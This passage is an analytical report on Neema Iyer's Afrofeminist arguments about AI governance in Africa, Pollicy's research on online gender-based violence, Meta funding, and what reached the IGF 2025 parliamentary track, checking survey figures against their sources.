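Timing is also a problem, because Iyer wants to prevent harm and a yearly audit finds it after a system has started making decisions. Governments would need a test to use before they buy a system, and the AI4D paper includes a section on assessing risk and impact. A 2025 Internet Governance Forum workshop proposed regular audits based on Afrofeminist principles, but for national data policies rather than individual AI systems.

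### Is it still early enough?

In the podcast episode *Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy with Neema Iyer*, dated 4 January 2022 in its listing, Iyer said that there was "not much AI across Africa" and that Africans were not yet seeing the discrimination and surveillance it had brought elsewhere. This gave them time to decide what they wanted.

Iyer's own writing suggests that it was already too late to prevent harm from some uses of AI in Africa, though the continent may have had less AI than others. Her Goethe-Institut essay, which seems to date from about 2020, cites the researcher Abeba Birhane's examples of facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, predatory small loans in Kenya and discriminatory biometric identity systems.

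Governments and companies have since made many of the decisions that Iyer hoped to influence. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. According to CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, Cassava Technologies scheduled its first AI computing centre for South Africa in June 2025, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. CIPIT (2026) describes how inequality can enter credit scoring, content moderation and digital identity systems in Africa, but cautions that the results vary by system and country.

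Iyer was worried about AI systems that governments buy, but her argument did not anticipate that people would also start using AI tools on their own. By early 2023, an applicant for a Pollicy fellowship had pasted text from ChatGPT straight into the form. Stricter procurement rules would have made no difference, because no ministry had signed a contract for the tool. Tools that people choose for themselves need other safeguards, such as consumer law and testing in African languages. Iyer's figures for women's access come from around 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how far women have taken up these tools.

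Some of the opportunity remains. *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024), a white paper from a November 2023 workshop in Nairobi, makes almost the same argument about generative AI, that Africans could still influence it while "things are not fixed". Each new technology does bring another chance to influence it, and a government that has not yet bought software for deciding who gets welfare can still refuse it. But this is a more modest claim than Iyer's, because it means intervening in one decision after another, often against established companies.

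It matters who makes those decisions, even where it is no longer early. The Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* argues that AI in Africa often reflects the priorities of governments, companies and donors in richer countries, and that this lets them define the problems AI should solve.

### What better technology cannot fix

Iyer does not expect AI to cure racism or misogyny. She told Mackereth that if people are racist, changing the technology only puts a "bandaid" over their racism. She said she felt for technology companies because their task was so immense, and called content moderation "a difficult problem with no clear solution".

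She went into more detail in December 2021 at a workshop on whether AI can moderate hate speech. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Challenges of Online Harms* (2021) summarises the session, so the wording may not be hers. Pollicy had studied abuse of women politicians during Uganda's 2021 election, using a database of hateful terms and workshops to collect local terms. Iyer said abusers attacked women over their personal lives and men over their politics. She also said there was too little good data to train AI on local forms of hate.

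Even a long list of hateful words would miss some threats. According to the workshop's takeaways, people sent pictures of machetes to women candidates in Uganda. A machete is an everyday tool, so a program can't identify the threat from the picture alone. Iyer said that platforms also tend to hide women's posts about racism or queer issues because their systems misclassify the posts as hate speech.

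A stricter filter would catch more abuse but hide more legitimate posts. Better data in local languages could reduce both the abuse missed and the legitimate posts hidden, which is why Iyer wants companies to pay researchers from the affected countries properly. The Nairobi white paper reports that large language models handle mixed languages much better than earlier tools did, although they still performed substantially worse in African languages than in English. The workshop's takeaways, by contrast, include the unqualified claim that AI cannot understand context or language.

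Iyer's sympathy for the companies has limits. She told Digital Earth that TikTok had censored phrases like "black lives" but not "white lives". A company cannot stop people from being racist on its platform, but it is responsible for a filter that treats users unequally.

### Donors and Facebook

Iyer also says that most of the money for African digital rights work comes from abroad, and that organisations often have to follow the donor's agenda. She cited a call for proposals on disinformation that was really aimed at China and Russia, and complained that donors bring their "proxy fights" to countries with problems of their own. People she interviewed for *Afrofeminist Data Futures* had similar experiences. One activist said donors kept asking for evidence, when a single death from unsafe abortion was reason enough for a feminist to act. Another applied for money to collect data on the trans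 community and was told this was not a priority.

AI could make fundraising easier without changing this relationship. In *How will funders respond to AI-generated proposals?*, Iyer (2023) says that ChatGPT does in minutes what used to take her hours. It can also help people whose good ideas funders reject because of their English. But she doubts that it will be a "great equaliser", since funders will simply receive more applications. If they use AI to review them, it may favour writing that resembles its own. Her alternatives include a lottery among eligible applicants, a single proposal that all funders accept, and letting the communities concerned help decide who gets the money. Only the last would take some control over the agenda away from donors. Iyer does not oppose the technology. She used an AI image generator, and then edited the results, for some of the illustrations in *Pivots,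 Perseverances and Pleasures* (Borokini, Nyamwire and colleagues, 2022), the last of Pollicy's three papers on African women and AI.

Facebook was her most awkward funder. Pollicy states that the company "supported and commissioned" the Afrofeminist study, which Iyer prefaced with "oddly enough" when she told Digital Earth about it. Four months after the study came out, she joined Facebook's advisory board on women's safety. Pollicy's *Afro Feminist Data Futures* page lists Meta as a partner, but the report's written acknowledgements name only individuals. They should have included the company too, because many readers will see the report and never visit the project page.

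Despite the funding, the report names Facebook among the Western companies that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure, recalls how Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, and describes how Instagram hides posts by queer people and sex workers. Facebook's influence is easier to see in Pollicy's task, which was to recommend how companies could share non-commercial data with feminist movements. This assumes that the companies should have the data. One focus group participant questioned that assumption, saying that because the platforms were part of the oppression of black and brown women, she was not sure it was "for them to collect data (for us)".

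There is still a good case for working with such a company. All the movements in the study depended on social media, and only the platforms can fix their reporting tools or hire moderators who know the local languages. Refusing Facebook's money would not have made Pollicy independent, since other donors have agendas too. In this case, Facebook also paid for published research that describes its failings.

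But Facebook could gain credibility from Iyer's presence and then ignore her advice. An adviser may also soften a criticism to keep her access, and outsiders couldn't tell. Iyer's complaint about donors applies more strongly here because this funder was also a subject of the research.

On balance, the study was worth doing with Facebook's money, because anyone can read its criticisms. The advisory board is harder to defend on those grounds, since outsiders can check little of the advice given in private. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* asks platforms to listen to feminists, hire them, and consider business models in which movements co-own the knowledge that comes from their data. Co-ownership would be a much better test than listening of whether the collaboration had changed anything, because listening is easy for a company and co-ownership would mean giving up some control.

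## What did Iyer tell legislators in 2025, and has this framing influenced AI governance?

Iyer spoke at two IGF sessions in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025, but only the second was meant for legislators. On 23 June, she joined a networking event for people working on online gender-based violence. The next morning, she sat on a panel with a Philippine member of parliament, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, regulators from the Netherlands and Portugal, and Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. She began with Pollicy's research on both days, so her argument depends partly on how good that research is.

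### The survey behind "one in three"

Iyer told the panel that Pollicy had surveyed 3,000 women across Africa. She said about one in three had experienced online violence, and that this had led them to delete their online identities. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Session 3 Click with Care Protecting Vulnerable Groups Online* (2025) includes a transcript of her remarks.

The published results are less dramatic. *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets* (Iyer, Nyamwire and Nabulega, 2020) reports interviews with 3,306 women in Addis Ababa, Dakar, Johannesburg, Kampala and Nairobi. About 930 of them (28.2%) had experienced online violence. Two-thirds of that group blocked the attacker, while 14.5% (about 135 women, or 4% of everyone surveyed) deleted or deactivated an account.

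"Across Africa" is also too broad. In one large city per country, the researchers interviewed women who were easy to reach and used the internet at least once a week. They warn that the results do not represent the women of any of the five countries. The report also gives the same figure, 28.2%, for the share of women who had experienced violence, the share who had become more concerned about their digital safety, and the average share of complaints that platforms left unresolved. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

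Other surveys have found much higher rates. *'Clicks that hurt'* (Omelo, 2026) reports that 67% of respondents in six African countries had experienced digital violence. At the 23 June session, a health and rights project said that 75% of the 300 young people it had studied in Ghana, Kenya, Colombia and Vietnam had experienced abuse involving technology. Results vary because researchers question different groups and define abuse differently. Pollicy's survey is good evidence that abuse is common among women who use the internet in large African cities, but it cannot give a rate for the continent.

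### Women candidates in Uganda

The second study, Pollicy's *Amplified Abuse* (2021), dealt with Uganda's January 2021 election, which the president called a "scientific election" because Covid-19 restrictions pushed campaigning online. It covered 202 Facebook and Twitter accounts belonging to 152 candidates and 50 other prominent people, according to APC. The researchers collected public comments (298,571 Twitter replies and 70,006 Facebook comments, according to the project page) and developed a machine learning model to tag the abuse.

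The researchers found sexual violence in comments on 18% of women's accounts and 8% of men's. Women also faced more trolling and body shaming, while men received slightly more insults and hate speech and considerably more satire. The findings support Iyer's statement that women politicians face sexualised abuse, although politicians of both sexes were often targets.

Iyer also told legislators that fear of abuse had kept many women politicians offline. The day before, she had also cited a lack of digital skills, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #232 Bringing Safety Communities Together a Fishbowl Style Event* (2025). Monitoring politicians' accounts cannot show how much each reason mattered, because women who stayed offline had no accounts to monitor.

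In the study, male candidates averaged 31 tweets and replies each in December 2020, and women averaged 14. On Facebook, however, 68% of the women's accounts were used at least once a week, compared with 50% of the men's. Pollicy also found that women were more likely to face abuse on Twitter than on Facebook. This fits Iyer's explanation, since women were less active where abuse was more likely, but they may instead have used Facebook because more of their voters were there. Either way, avoiding social media can be expensive for a candidate because, as Iyer pointed out, social media costs much less than rallies or radio advertisements, which many women cannot afford.

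Iyer said Pollicy planned to repeat the analysis for the January 2026 election. Interviews with women who chose not to open accounts would help more with the question of fear than another set of comments.

### Are many perpetrators minors?

On 23 June, Iyer said that most research on online violence focuses on victims, so her team had asked why people commit it. She said that "quite a big proportion" of the perpetrators were minors, who learned the behaviour from their peers. She gave no percentage and did not describe the sample.

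Two publications from the previous year do not support the finding. Carrillo, Bogado and Kostic (2024) drew on more than 50 documents and a series of workshops for *Perpetrators of Gender-Based Violence Online*, with help from Pollicy staff. They call the lack of separate data on minors who commit abuse a critical gap. Saturday, Kakande and colleagues (2024) presented five profiles that Kenyan women content creators helped devise in *Profiling Perpetrator Personas for TFGBV* (technology-facilitated gender-based violence). Four profiles are of women aged 24 to 39, and the fifth is of a group of men with university degrees.

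The profiles are fictional characters meant to help victims understand abuse, so they cannot show who commits most of it. They don't match the five-city survey, in which men committed 76% of the Ugandan cases. Age is harder to establish than sex. In Ethiopia, 90% of the women affected said the attacker was a stranger or they did not know who it was. Researchers could question young people about their own behaviour, but Carrillo and colleagues note that this requires parental consent and schools' involvement.

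The answer affects what governments should do. Iyer wants adults to teach children empathy and good behaviour online, and researchers to look at games such as Roblox and Fortnite. Both ideas are sensible even if minors commit only a small share of the abuse, but school lessons would not stop organised attacks by adults. One Kenyan woman in the 2020 study believed that someone had paid people to troll her.

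Iyer did not present this finding to the parliamentary panel, although she mentioned the radicalisation of minors. The third study she presented there was Pollicy's literature-based work on the risks of AI for African women.

### The argument to parliamentarians

The moderator asked Iyer what existing laws fail to address. She began with unequal access. Some women have no internet connection or digital skills, while others are online every day, so no single safety measure will suit them all. Language makes this worse, because Uganda has about 50 languages and platforms have little commercial reason to support them.

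Iyer then argued that inaction makes abuse seem normal. A woman who reports street harassment may find that the police do nothing, and then have the same experience with a platform. Research by Iyer and colleagues provides some support. Of the Ugandan women who had reported abuse to a platform, 57% said it remained unresolved, but in Senegal up to 75% said the platform had removed the content. Both figures rest on very few cases, because only about 115 women in all five cities had made a report.

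Her most serious accusation was that governments had used cybercrime and data protection laws to punish women, activists and dissenters. Iyer gave no examples on the panel, but the 2020 report describes a 2014 case in Uganda in which a woman faced a charge under the Anti-Pornography Act after somebody shared her private material without her consent. The report also describes Uganda's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it an offence to wilfully and repeatedly use electronic messages to disturb someone's peace. A prosecutor could use this law against a stalker, or against a citizen who keeps criticising an official.

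Survivors in South Africa can face a similar risk. According to the Mail & Guardian, a report found that people accused of harassment could use the law against survivors by claiming defamation. Four of the nine South Africans interviewed for the report confirmed this. These examples show how misuse happens but not how often, and none involves a data protection law.

Anusha Rahman Khan, who as minister introduced Pakistan's cybercrime law in 2016, defended tougher legislation from the floor. She said the law had introduced 28 new penalties and that the groups opposing it had served commercial interests. She also said that in Pakistan one slur could drive a girl to suicide before anyone removed the post. Dad replied that civil society has to hold both governments and platforms to account.

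Khan's example is a reason for strong laws, but it also supports Iyer's complaint that removing content comes too late. Iyer did not explain how to write a law that protects victims and is hard to misuse. Raoul Manuel, the Philippine legislator, offered part of an answer. He objected to an unwritten arrangement that let his government ask Meta to remove content, because no law specified what could be removed. Clear legal grounds would at least let the public and the courts check such requests.

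Iyer's last point was that laws concentrate on criminal penalties and takedowns and do not address how platforms are designed. Ethiopia's 2020 hate speech proclamation, for example, requires platforms to remove harmful content within 24 hours and the broadcasting authority to publish a report on whether they comply. Neither requirement covers the software that recommends a post to thousands of people in those 24 hours. Iyer and colleagues add that it is unclear what the authority could do if a large foreign company refused to comply.

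### Prompts, hidden posts and age checks

Later in the session, Iyer suggested "design friction", which means making harmful content slightly harder to post. For example, a platform could ask a user who writes an insult whether they really want to send it. She also said that such methods could be dangerous, because platforms had used shadow banning (hiding someone's posts without telling them) against feminists and marginalised people.

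The two methods differ, though, because someone who sees a prompt can still publish, while someone whose post a platform hides may never find out. The danger Iyer described is therefore a better argument against secret hiding than against prompts. But prompts work only when the software recognises the insult, so they would do little for Ugandans writing in a language the platform doesn't support.

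Iyer said that in a perfect world, governments, civil society and platforms would decide together what algorithms show and hide. She also called for more audits and transparency. She did not say how the three groups would settle disagreements, which matters because she had just accused governments of using the law against their critics.

Iyer told the panel that Meta sometimes consults her on design decisions as a member of its women's safety board. The IGF's own captions, *Click with care Protecting vulnerable groups online* (2025), read "a Coalition" where Iyer named the board, so anyone relying on them would miss her connection to a company that several speakers had criticised.

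Iyer was firmest when Andrew Campling, a trustee of the Internet Watch Foundation, asked whether governments should require age checks that preserve privacy, and the scanning of messages on users' devices for child abuse material. "Absolutely not," she replied. She lives in Australia, which had passed a social media ban for children, and said she had no idea how the ban would work. She argued that age checks would give people's data to platforms and that children would get around them anyway.

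This is a strong objection to a system in which everyone uploads a passport to Facebook, but a weaker one to the kind Campling described, in which a separate service could confirm that a user is over a certain age and reveal nothing else. Iyer did not discuss that possibility or treat message scanning as a separate question. If many perpetrators really are minors, platforms may also need to know roughly how old users are before they can design protections for them.

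### What reached the parliamentary track's conclusions

The legislators' conclusions, published in IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), overlap with much of what Iyer asked for but are usually more general.

| Iyer's concern or request | Nearest passage in the document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent and audited algorithms | Standards for algorithmic accountability and transparency | Audits |
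| Design that prevents abuse | Platform design in line with human rights | Prompts or other friction |
| Neglected languages | Research on election threats in languages other than English; equal protection for all users | A duty to moderate in local languages |
| Laws turned against women and dissenters | Laws that respect free expression; sharing good and bad practices, especially for women | Any mention that governments have misused cybercrime laws |
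| Shared decisions about algorithms | Policymaking that involves civil society and under-represented groups | Shared control over what algorithms show |

The document names neither Iyer nor Pollicy, but this proves little because it doesn't credit any panellists. According to IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), the organisers circulated a draft on 24 June, the same morning as Iyer's panel. Much of the text must therefore have been written before she spoke, or before anyone could have added her remarks. Participants then asked for additions on the inclusion of women and on balancing security with free expression. Iyer cares about both, but nothing in the record connects the additions with her.

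One other request is much easier to trace. An Algerian delegate, speaking for a regional parliamentary assembly, asked that each country be free to regulate the digital space according to its own society and culture. The final document says that each parliament does so "in accordance with its own legal, cultural and societal frameworks". The request has a known date and nearly identical wording, which is good evidence of influence. A government could also use that wording to defend the kind of law Iyer had warned about.

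The statement is not binding, so it would not have changed any rules even if it had matched Iyer's requests exactly. The organisers send it to national parliaments, which can ignore it. One participant asked how it would become "more than talk", and another wanted a table showing what countries had achieved each year.

### Citations without the colonial argument

When the five-city survey came out, Iyer told Global Voices in *Toward a cyberfeminist future* (2020) that it aimed to inform policy with evidence. The survey has at least reached people who write policy proposals, since the Tony Blair Institute's *Ten-Point Strategy Towards Ending Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* cites both it and the Ugandan election study.

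The strategy appears to misstate the survey result, giving 51.6% as a share of all respondents. In the survey, 28.2% of the women had become more concerned about their safety, and 51.6% of those said this was because they had experienced or witnessed online violence. That is about 15% of everyone surveyed.

The survey's main result has spread further, sometimes without Pollicy's name. Digital Watch's *One in three women in five countries in Africa* rounds 28.2% up to a third in its headline. After the parliamentary panel, CADE's *Protecting the vulnerable online* repeated the figure as one in three African women, although the survey covered women in five cities, and mentioned neither Iyer nor Pollicy. People Daily's *Urgent action needed to prevent surge in digital violence in Africa*, from 2026, is more precise, giving 28% and stating that the study covered five countries.

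All these citations are about online violence. None uses Iyer's idea of digital extractivism or connects her work with a change to an AI rule. Iyer did not use the term on the parliamentary panel either. She mentioned labour exploitation and laws borrowed from the West, but did not give legislators the full comparison with colonialism. Meta's advisory board may have given her a more direct route to influence. She told the panel how difficult design decisions were, but did not name one that her advice had changed.

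### Others made the comparison too

Writers were already comparing AI with colonialism when Iyer and her colleagues published their study of digital extractivism in 2021. Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" appeared in 2020, as did "Decolonial AI" by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. "Decolonial AI" discusses companies that test early versions of their systems on vulnerable populations, which is one of Iyer's nine forms of extraction. The clearest link is from Birhane to Iyer, whose Goethe-Institut essay cites Birhane's examples.

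This makes it hard to credit Iyer when someone else uses similar language. The entrepreneur Kate Kallot compared data extraction with colonisation in a 2026 BBC interview, but she could have taken the idea from any of these writers or reached it independently. On the parliamentary panel, Malaysia's deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that her country was too weak to bargain alone with Meta and Google and that Southeast Asian countries should negotiate as a bloc. Iyer's 2021 study makes almost the same case for Africa, but there is no reason to think that Teo got it from her.

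Claims about Iyer's influence on African policy need the same caution, and the dates rule some of them out. The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, before Pollicy existed, so the convention's original text cannot reflect her work. African leaders decided in early 2020 to negotiate rules on electronic commerce within the continental free trade area. Iyer's study recommended using the trade area for this purpose a year later, so it cannot have prompted the decision, though it could in principle have influenced the details of the digital trade protocol that leaders adopted in 2024. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also came late enough for her to have influenced it. Showing that she did would take a citation, a submission or a drafting record, because many other people were raising the same concerns about African data, languages and women.
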